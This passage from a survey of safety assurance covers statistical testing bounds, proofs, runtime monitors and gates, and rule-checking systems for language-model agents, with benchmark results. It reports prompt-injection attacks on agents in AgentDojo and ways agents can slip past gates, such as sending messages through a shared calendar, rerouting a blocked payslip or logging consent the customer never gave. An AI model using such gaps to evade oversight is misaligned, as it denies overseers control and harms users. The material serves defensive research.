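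In a second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and sensor guarantees covered 53% of the scenes, and eight hours of simulation raised the bound to 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for simulation alone. Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the car by hand, but an AI coding assistant wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every step, so an error by the assistant could not have produced a false proof, but Vibecheck has no such protection.

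### What a clean series of tests shows

The drone never violated its rule in the 1,752 flights of the simulation-only comparison, yet the bound was 99.61% and not 100%. If each run violates the rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

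After 3,000 runs without a violation, the bound is about 0.1%. A system that fails at exactly that rate would violate the rule about 1,000 times in a million runs. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs, and a single violation among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%. (Vin and colleagues demand 99.9% confidence, for which the 3 in the formula becomes 6.9.)

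The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true rate is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such test series are clean. Developers lose this protection if they keep changing the system until a series is clean. If twenty successive versions all fail at a rate of 0.1% and each gets its own 3,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one series is clean. ScenicProver fixes the number of runs in advance to avoid the related mistake of stopping when the results look good.

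The bound also applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and the failure rate of a car with network B depends on the road. If each test run has a 0.01% chance of a low sun and the car fails whenever the sun is low, the testers should expect 0.3 violations in 3,000 runs and have a 74% chance of finding none. On a road where the sun is low in 1% of runs, the same car fails about 10,000 times in a million runs, which is ten times the rate given by the bound.

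*Science of Safe AI* identifies this dependence on the input distribution and the danger of missing rare events as weaknesses of statistical guarantees. Testers can reduce the danger by running a separate series of tests for each difficult condition, but only for the conditions they think of. With 3,000 runs at low sun, for example, they would find the defect in network B almost at once.

Simulation adds another gap, because a program generates the images and the physics. Vin and colleagues say their guarantee holds for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Testers can drive some of the simulated scenes on a real track and compare the results, although they will probably have far fewer real runs than simulated ones.

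### Whether the assumptions hold

Proofs have a similar limit, because they cover only the environment in the model. The braking proof, for example, is about a modelled car, not a real one. Defenders of formal proof argue that a proof at least states its assumptions, so other people can check it. Eberhart and colleagues value proofs partly as a record of the safety argument that outsiders can examine.

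This is a good reply for many assumptions. An engineer can measure whether the car decelerates at 8 m/s² with worn tyres, and whether the delay is half a second. If the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the same formula gives the new distance of 65 metres. The manufacturer can then install a better camera or limit the speed in rain.

A proof can also establish what remains true when an assumption fails. Eberhart and colleagues studied a car that must pull over and stop at a given place. Their first control strategy guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, provided the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car switches to a second strategy, which guarantees only that it avoids a collision. They proved both guarantees, but the car has to detect the change of speed while it is driving.

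The reply works less well for assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the braking formula leaves out the slope of the road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so the braking distance grows from 25 to 26.6 metres and the car stops 3.4 metres from the obstacle instead of 5. The proof contains no mistake, and a reviewer who checked only the listed assumptions would not find the problem. A formal model makes the missing slope easier to notice, since every force in it has to appear in an equation, but somebody still has to check whether any forces are missing.

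Other assumptions are written down but still cannot be checked completely. For example, "The network recognises every obstacle at 40 to 42 metres" is clear, but testers can only test a sample of the possible pictures. The car cannot check this assumption on the road either, because it has no list of the real obstacles to compare with the network's output. *Science of Safe AI* also mentions this limit.

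One could assume less about the environment and prove safety even when it is much more hostile, but the workshop participants were concerned that this might produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s that always allows for ice, on which it can decelerate at perhaps 1 m/s², would have to start braking 215 metres before anything that might be an obstacle, and the driver behind may not expect that.

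## Monitoring and preventing unsafe traces during operation

A proof made before deployment applies to a car only while the proof's assumptions hold, and some of them can fail on the road. Developers therefore add programs that check the system as it runs. A monitor reads the trace and reports violations, and a gate can stop a proposed action before it takes effect. If the assistant emails a payslip to a stranger, a monitor can alert the user only after the email has been sent, but a gate could have blocked it. However, a gate that mistakes a harmless action for a violation interrupts harmless work, while a monitor that makes the same mistake only raises a false alarm.

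### Three verdicts

A monitor has only ever read a finite beginning of the trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, proposed three verdicts for this situation:

- **Violated:** every continuation breaks the specification, so the trace so far is a bad prefix.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies the specification.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

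For the rule "no transfer before approval", the monitor's verdict starts as *undecided*. It changes to *satisfied* when approval comes, or to *violated* if a transfer comes first, and after that it never changes.

For "every request is eventually answered", the verdict is *undecided* forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $u$ be any finite trace, $r$ a request and $a$ an answer, and let $P$ be the set of traces that satisfy the rule. Then

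$$u\,r\,r\,r\ldots \notin P \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\,a\,a\,a\ldots \in P$$

If only requests follow $u$, they are never answered, but if only answers follow, every request in $u$ has an answer after it. So neither final verdict is correct after $u$, whatever $u$ contains.

Some rules can be monitored for only part of a trace. Suppose the assistant must make no transfer before approval and must also eventually answer every request. The monitor can report a transfer made before approval. After approval, only the rule about requests remains, and the monitor can no longer reach a final verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) calls a property weakly monitorable if at least one finite trace leads to a final verdict, as here, and strongly monitorable if every finite trace can be extended to one that does. Other definitions exist, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* calls the term's meaning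 "murky". Strong monitorability seems more useful to a developer, because a monitor for a weakly monitorable rule can lose the ability to reach a final verdict on its first day and keep reporting *undecided* as before.

Even strong monitorability sets no limit on how long a verdict may take. *Time for Timed Monitorability* therefore adds a stricter version that limits the number of events before a verdict. It also considers the earliest time at which a final verdict is possible. If a technician must inspect the brakes between the tenth and the twelfth hour of operation, nothing that happens in the first nine hours can determine whether this requirement is met, so there is no point in checking the monitor during that time.

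Some monitors split *undecided* into "presumably violated", when a request is open, and "presumably satisfied", when none is. This is useful on a dashboard. If somebody has to act on the verdict, a deadline for answering each request is better, because the monitor can report a definite violation as soon as the deadline passes with the request still open.

### Watching and halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, argued that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch the steps of a running program and halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating system protections work this way.

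The mechanism observes a single execution, so the rule must depend only on that execution. This excludes hyperproperties such as non-interference. The rule is therefore a set $P$ of permitted traces, which here includes finite traces because a program may stop at any time.

The mechanism also has no information about the future. If the trace so far is unacceptable, it can't let the program continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, since the program might stop immediately. For any finite trace $u$ that the mechanism rejects, it must therefore reject every continuation as well:

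$$u \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; u\,v \notin P \text{ for every } v$$

Finally, the mechanism can only halt a program after finitely many steps, so every forbidden trace must have a finite beginning that is already forbidden:

$$t \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning of } t \text{ is not in } P$$

Together, the two conditions mean that every forbidden trace starts with a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

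Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller. A mechanism can enforce the rule that the seller does nothing else between taking a customer's payment and serving that customer. But it can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller can take the money and stop, and halting the seller would not help the customer.

A mechanism of this kind can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter trace property. For example, it could forbid the assistant to send anything after opening the user's private files. This would block the revealing "Best regards", but also every harmless email the user wanted sent afterwards.

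Not every safety property can be enforced. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Every violation has a bad prefix, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the mechanism can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. The person waiting doesn't get the resource in either case, so enforcing the rule does not guarantee access.

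The argument also assumes that the mechanism observes every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the mechanism. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the predicate *send* has to cover them all. For example, a gate on `send_email` does not stop an assistant from sending messages through a shared calendar if it can write to one.

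### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. Their edit automaton can suppress actions and insert its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that its output trace always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a trace unchanged if the trace already obeys the policy.

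One example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, so a monitor can't enforce it just by halting the program. An edit automaton can enforce it by suppressing each action while the program continues as if the action had taken effect. When the program writes the audit record, the automaton releases everything in the original order. If the program never writes the record, nothing takes effect, and a trace in which nothing happens satisfies the rule. Databases use a similar method to make sure that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

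The method works for rules that permit an infinite trace exactly when they permit infinitely many of its finite beginnings, because the automaton can release what it holds each time the trace so far is permitted. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties. The rule must also permit the empty trace, and a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is permitted. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

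Ray uses the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", in which one confirmation covers all earlier payments. An edit automaton would handle it like this:

| The assistant's action | Released | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| *pay* | nothing | *pay* |
| *pay* | nothing | *pay, pay* |
| *confirm* | *pay, pay, confirm* | nothing |

Even this can fail if each payment needs its own confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for a program that opens and closes files or other resources. Suppose the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous one is confirmed:

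$$\textit{pay}_1,\ \textit{pay}_2,\ \textit{confirm}_1,\ \textit{pay}_3,\ \textit{confirm}_2,\ \textit{pay}_4,\ \ldots$$

Every payment gets its confirmation, so the trace is permitted. But at least one payment is always awaiting confirmation, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release everything. It could release $\textit{pay}_1$ and $\textit{confirm}_1$ together and keep $\textit{pay}_2$ for later, but this would change the order of events, which strict transparency forbids.

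The more serious problem is that many actions can't be held back. Ligatti and colleagues mention email, where a mechanism can't wait for the reply before deciding whether to send the message.

Ray turns this into a proof for a gate that must immediately allow or block each payment, when payments cannot be reversed. Suppose the assistant proposes its first payment. If the gate blocks it, it interferes with the trace *pay, confirm*, which the rule permits. If the gate allows it, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be undone. No such gate can therefore be both sound and transparent for this rule.

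The designer's options depend on who confirms a payment. If the user does, the designer can require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that a gate can enforce. If the recipient has to confirm that the money arrived, withholding the payment also prevents the confirmation. The designer could then forbid new payments while three are unconfirmed. This is also a safety property, and it limits the loss without ruling it out.

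### Events that a gate cannot block

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explain cases like Schneider's clock by dividing events into those a mechanism can block and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units.

The mechanism can block logins but not failures or ticks of the clock. It can enforce the rule on logins by counting ticks after a failure and blocking every login until enough have passed. But it can't enforce the rule on deliveries. Three ticks after a request, the delivery could still come in time. If it doesn't, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the mechanism can't block that tick. A mechanism that refused every request would avoid violations, but it would also refuse requests that the system would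 have served in time.

Their theorem gives exact conditions. The rule must permit the empty trace, and a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be continued into a permitted one. The new condition is about the events that the mechanism can only observe. If $u$ is not a bad prefix and such an event $o$ can happen next, then

$$u\,o \text{ is not a bad prefix either}$$

Every violation must therefore happen at an action that the mechanism can block. When the rule is a table like the one for revocation, a designer can check this by looking for an unblockable event that leads to *violated*. The check is harder when the rule is an LTL formula. Basin and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-complete, and that it takes still more computation if the formula contains time limits.

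The condition also helps to decide where to put a gate. In the earlier example, the assistant drafts emails into an outbox, and a mail program sends them later. A gate between the assistant and the outbox can block *draft* but not *send*, so after *draft, revoke* it cannot stop the mail program from sending the email and breaking the revocation rule. A gate between the mail program and the network can block *send* and so enforce the rule.

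### Acting before it is too late

A collision is also an event that no gate can block. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 30 metres to stop and is 28 metres from an obstacle. A monitor that checks only the rule "the car never collides" reports *undecided*, because the car has not yet hit anything. But even if the car brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s. A gate that checked each action only for an immediate collision would have allowed every action that led to this point.

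The gate must instead keep the car in states from which a safe continuation exists, whatever the surroundings do. For a finite model, a program can compute these states by elimination. Let $W_0$ be all states that do not themselves violate the rule. Then remove every state in which no action is certain to stay inside the set, and repeat:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some action, every possible next state is in } W_k \,\}$$

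When a round removes nothing, the program stops and calls the remaining set $W$.

A car on a row of squares is enough to test this. At each step, the car keeps its speed or changes it by one, up to a maximum of 3, then moves forward by its new speed. It collides if its distance to the obstacle falls to zero or below.

| Speed | Distances removed in round 1 | Distances removed in round 2 | Distances left in $W$ |
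|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 | none | 2 or more |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 or more |

At speed 3 and distance 3, the car can brake to speed 2, which takes it to distance 1 without a collision. Braking again brings it to speed 1 and distance 0, which is a collision. The second round therefore removes the state with speed 3 and distance 3 too. A gate that uses $W$ must act before the car reaches that state. At speed 3 and distance 6, keeping the speed would take the car to distance 3, so the gate makes it brake.

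For learned policies, people call such a gate a shield. The network proposes an action, and the shield lets it through if every possible next state is in $W$. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action that keeps the system in $W$, which by construction always exists. A car that starts in $W$ therefore never leaves it, even if the network proposes accelerating at every step. This guarantee requires no analysis of the network, unlike a proof by invariant.

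Ray points out that a shield's guarantee assumes a correct way to check the state and a finite model of the surroundings. A shield that takes its distances from network B will not brake for the obstacle against the low sun, so it needs radar or some other source. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, $W$ may be empty. Researchers have extended shields to surroundings that behave randomly, where the aim is to keep the risk low instead of excluding it. Two shields can also conflict, for example when one requires hard braking because of the lorry ahead and the other forbids it because of the car behind. Designers therefore have to compute one $W$ for both rules.

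The email assistant is a much easier case. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no effect outside the assistant, so blocking leaves the trace of effects unchanged and cannot turn it into a bad prefix. Blocking is therefore always safe, and the gate only needs to check the next action. Blocking is not always safe when doing nothing can cause harm. If the assistant must warn a nurse within a minute of an alarm, the deadline can still pass after its message is blocked. Ray's model deliberately leaves out delays and retries caused by a block, so it does not cover rules like this.

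### What a gate can enforce with correct predicates

For an assistant like this, Ray determines exactly which rules a gate can enforce. Before each action the gate receives the history of effects, the proposed action and the values of the predicates, for instance whether the recipient is approved. Suppose first that these values are always correct. Then a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise bad prefixes. (The rule must permit at least one trace.)

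The gate runs an automaton for the rule and blocks any action that would move the automaton into its *violated* state. An assistant that follows the rule never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace $x$ with no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of $x$ is also the beginning of some permitted trace. Suppose the assistant proposes the actions of $x$ one after another. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would on a permitted trace with the same beginning. Transparency requires it to allow the action on the permitted trace, so it must also allow the action on $x$. The gate therefore allows all of $x$. Ray also shows that random decisions don't help, and that a gate that can replace actions as well as block them can't enforce any additional rules.

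Schneider's theorem gives only a necessary condition, because his programs also face events that a monitor cannot block, such as the passage of time. Ray's result gives a necessary and sufficient condition, because the traces contain only the assistant's own actions, all of which the gate can block.

Ray's gates have a finite number of states, some registers for data such as names, and a counter for each recipient. This memory is enough to enforce the transfer cap. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day, using the date from a trusted clock, and blocks any transfer that would take the counter over 500 euros. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter ever has to return to zero.

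Finding out what a set of rules does can be harder than enforcing it. A rule that blocks a transfer if the recipient's total is both above 500 euros and below 400 never blocks anything, and a good editing tool would warn its author. Ray proves that no tool can determine for every rule whether it ever blocks anything, if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions can imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule that carries out one instruction for each event and blocks the event at which the imitated program halts. The rule therefore blocks something exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. A gate could still enforce the rule easily, since it only has to carry out one instruction at a time.

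The question becomes decidable, in PSPACE, if counters never decrease, each rule compares a counter only with fixed numbers, and the counters of different recipients do not affect each other. Deciding it may still take a lot of computation. Once Ana's total passes 500 euros it stays above 500, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as one value. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because any recipient who can exceed the cap can do so without the others. The cap and the revocation rule meet these conditions, but a cap that subtracts refunds does not, because its counter can decrease. A developer may still be able to analyse that rule, but Ray's method does not guarantee an answer.

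### The cost of fallible predicates

When the gate relies on a classifier to decide whether an email contains personal data, the classifier's false alarms block permitted emails and its misses let forbidden ones through. The classifier usually gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses but blocks more permitted actions.

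Ray tests this on an artificial classifier whose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The average score is 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. From these curves one can calculate the price of each level of safety:

| Violations missed | Threshold | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43% |
| 0.1% | −0.59 | 72% |

The best rule compares how likely the available information is for a violation and for a harmless action, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough. By a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson, no other rule using the same information does better, so combining the scores differently or adding software around the classifier can't reduce errors below this limit. Giving the classifier more information, such as the earlier conversation, may lower the limit, though a particular classifier might use the extra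 text badly.

Real classifiers come without a formula for their scores, so the developer has to set the threshold from examples. Suppose there are $n$ known violations and the gate may miss a share $\beta$ of future ones. Ray uses a standard method, conformal calibration, which sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score among the examples, with

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\beta \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $k$ is zero, the gate blocks everything. The guarantee holds on average over the choice of examples, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that the future violations come from the same source as the examples.

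For $\beta = 5\%$, the gate blocks everything unless it is calibrated on at least 19 violations. Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 written instructions, 35 of which stood for violations. Only half of the 35 were used for calibration, fewer than the 19 needed, so at 5% all 23 gates blocked everything. At 10%, a gate based on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The test used instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a classifier in a real assistant might do better or worse.

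Long sessions make the shortage worse. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step session to at most 5%, Ray's simplest method divides the 5% by 20. This allows a miss rate of only 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division, and 19 recorded sessions can be enough in principle, but these sessions must resemble future ones as a whole, including the order of events.

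### When blocking changes what comes next

All these calculations assume that blocking an action does not influence later proposals. But if a gate stops an assistant from emailing a payslip, the assistant may try to upload it to a shared folder instead.

Ray proves that recordings made without a gate can't always show how much this matters. Consider two assistants, A and B, that each make two proposals. For both, the first proposal is a violation half the time, and if it goes through, the second is always harmless. If the first is blocked, A's second proposal is also harmless, but B's is a violation half the time. The classifier gives every proposal the same score, so its scores can't distinguish A from B.

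A gate that must stop every violation has to block the first proposal from both assistants. With A, it can allow the second proposal, so it blocks an average of 0.5 harmless proposals per session. With B, it has to block the second proposal as well, which raises the average to one. Without a gate, the recordings of A and B follow the same distribution, and so do their scores. No analysis of these recordings and scores, however many there are, can determine which average to expect, so someone has to run the assistant with the gate in place to find out.

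Ray did this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent was a small language model with seven billion parameters. Two gates used language models with three and seven billion parameters as classifiers, and each condition had 949 runs:

| | No gate | Gate with the 7-billion model | Gate with the 3-billion model |
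|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gates had different thresholds, so the table does not show that the smaller model is the better classifier. The stricter gate clearly prevented attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The milder gate reduced attacks from 45 to 30, but this reduction was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks. In the 560 office runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

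Ray then repeated the 389 runs outside the office group and compared the outcomes task by task. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. For the milder gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking leads the agent to take a different sequence of actions.

That is plausible, but some of the five, and some of the 22, could instead be ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, the same 389 combinations of task and attack produced 45 successful attacks in the original experiment and 38 in the repeat, although the settings were meant to be identical. Running the agent twice without a gate and counting the attacks that succeed in only one of the two runs would show how many to expect by chance.

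## Trace rules tested on language-model agents

Ray's gates used a language model to judge each call. Other researchers write explicit rules about the order and content of an agent's actions and use an ordinary program to check whether the agent follows them. This section covers four such systems, which their developers tested mainly on simulated customer service and office work.

### A run as a list of tool calls

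A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. The usual trace is a list of these calls with their arguments and results. A shop's customer-service agent might leave this one:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user` | an email address | user 17 |
| 2 | `get_order` | order 1001 | a camera, paid for by credit card |
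| 3 | `refund` | order 1001, credit card | accepted |

A program can read these fields without interpreting any text. The predicate "the tool is `refund`" is never wrong, so rules that need only such fields avoid classifier errors.

The list doesn't contain the model's reasons. If the agent runs a script, the list contains the call that started the script but not what the script did. It may also leave out the conversation, where the customer would give the consent that many policies require. One of the teams below therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer agreed. But the agent makes that call itself, so it could record an approval that the customer never gave.

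Many of the rules in these studies have the same shape. A risky call is permitted only if an earlier call made the necessary check, and both calls must concern the same thing:

$$\forall c:\;\; \textit{risky}(c) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists c' \prec c:\;\; \textit{check}(c') \wedge \textit{match}(c', c)$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are calls in the trace, and $c' \prec c$ means that $c'$ came first.

### Checking a call as the model proposes it

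*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rule language has predicates such as *Before*, *After* and *Forall*, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not". One rule for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer with `find_user_id_by_email` before it opens an order with `get_order_details`, and that customer must own the order. The trace may not include the order's owner, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database just before the `get_order_details` call and adds it to the trace.

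When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver then looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, the trace with the new call is a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver does not finish within two minutes, which can block a compliant call but cannot let a violation through.

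Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any call Agent-C allows. A rule such as "close every file you open" can remain unfulfilled until the session ends. Agent-C then checks whether the agent has met all such obligations and, if it hasn't, marks the session as ended in error. The proof assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime, and it doesn't cover whether the formal rules match the shop's policy.

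They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. These are the retail results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model:

| Safeguard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
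| AgentSpec, rules triggered by particular actions | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

With this model, the agent completed 38.7% of the airline tasks under AgentSpec and 35.8% under Agent-C. Averaged over both domains, a task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard. The evaluation did not measure false blocks.

For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in five of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C it never did, but this follows from the definitions. A run counted as harmful only if it also broke the policy, and no run with Agent-C broke the formal rules. An agent that did damage while obeying every formal rule would also have had no runs counted as harmful.

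### Rules drafted from documentation

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from the documentation of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. A language model drafts formal rules from the text, and a solver checks them against the trace.

The main example comes from automated-driving software, where an agent processes video from a moving car to find other moving objects. The agent first estimates how the camera itself moved, then uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The policy requires it to validate such an estimate before using it. In one recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never the estimate. Each call looked harmless on its own, and the run was a violation only because that validation was missing. In the shape above, the risky call uses a value, the check validates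 a value, and the two match if they involve the same value.

The language has six basic forms, including "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". The solver receives the facts of the run and one rule. If they contradict each other, the run has broken the rule, and the solver identifies the step responsible. In a live system, VIGIL would make this check before the pending call takes effect.

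The verdict is correct for the drafted rule as long as the record of tool calls is complete. Li and colleagues give one example of an incomplete record and one of an inaccurate rule. In the first, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check, but the trace contained only the call that started the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In the second, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment.

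They tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found far more violations than the language-model judge, with slightly more false alarms. But the sample suits VIGIL, because a language model first picked out cases whose documentation stated an enforceable rule for most of the recorded runs, and almost half of the final sample were violations. If only 1% of an agent's runs broke a rule, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones in 1,000 runs.

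The analysis took an average of 4.4 seconds per run. Drafting the rules took 4.05 seconds and the solver took 0.27, so reusing saved rules could avoid most of the delay. The test used recorded runs, so it could not measure whether agents would still complete their tasks.

Li and colleagues also monitored 216 runs that used skills published by companies and open-source projects. They replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one run, the skill instructed the agent to stop if a Databricks program was missing or outdated, but the agent continued after its version check failed. In another, an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors because NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The defect was in the documentation, so a monitor that took its rules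 only from that documentation could not have found it.

### The same rules for blocking and for scoring

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use temporal logic on finite traces. Their system, ContrAgent, has a fixed list of predicates that a program can compute, such as whether the agent called a tool or how often it has done so. Each contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption holds. One guarantee concerns refunds:

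$$(\neg\textit{refund}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{approve}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\textit{refund} \Rightarrow \textit{amount} \le 42)$$

The agent may not issue a refund before approval, and no refund may exceed 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund after approval, ContrAgent blocks the call and shows the agent which rule the call would have broken. Like the earlier rule on transfers and approval, this formula is violated if approval never comes, even when nobody wants a refund. A second version in the paper corrects this.

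After each event, ContrAgent simplifies the formula to what the agent still has to satisfy, and it blocks a call if the result is *false*. Every such block is justified under the formal rule. But ContrAgent may not immediately detect that the remaining formula is impossible to satisfy, so it can allow a call that makes a later violation unavoidable. It also relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully.

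Xiao and colleagues ran live agents on SOPBench, a set of tasks in seven services such as a bank and a library. The service's procedure permits some of the customers' requests and forbids others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per service:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
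| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The second language model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted ones. When the agent used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% with the procedure only in the prompt, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68% instead of 90%.

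These results depend on unusually good rules. SOPBench provides each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which the team could convert directly into contracts, whereas most companies have only a written policy. Even so, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models and model versions. The team attributes the misses to missing rules, because correcting the most important predicate raised the share caught by just 0.3 percentage points. For 19 of the 23, the contracts wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe runs.

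### Checking the plan before the first call

A gate may block a call after the agent has already taken steps that it can't undo. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent first write a plan as a small program with branches. A program verifier then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules.

The rules are first-order formulas about the trace. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. The check must be for the same reservation and must return *true*. One plan in the paper looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether any flights have been flown. The model then receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no plan passes, Soteria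 continues with the best partly verified one.

While the agent works, a monitor tests each proposed call against the trace so far and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the remaining steps of its plan to find another way to proceed. A verified plan can also cover steps that must come later, such as reading a file back after writing it. The guarantee assumes that each tool behaves as its formal description states. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the run.

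A formally enforced rule can still be too weak. The rule on cancellations, for example, doesn't require the check to be recent. If the agent checks on Monday, the passenger flies on Tuesday and the agent cancels on Wednesday, the trace satisfies the rule. Agent-C queries the database just before a call, which would avoid this problem.

Verified plans alone did not prevent all violations, because the agent often departs from its plan and the proof covers only the plan. On 50 airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 54% of runs were free of violations when the agent used unverified plans, and 58% when it used verified plans built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor raised the share of violation-free runs to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without a violation from 38% to 62%.

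### Useful runs and conforming runs

He and colleagues report separately how many tasks an agent completed and how many it completed without breaking a rule. Their results for GPT-5.4-mini on 43 long tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a terminal, show why both figures are necessary:

| Safeguard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a violation |
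|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| AgentSpec | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Soteria | 43 | 5 | 5 |

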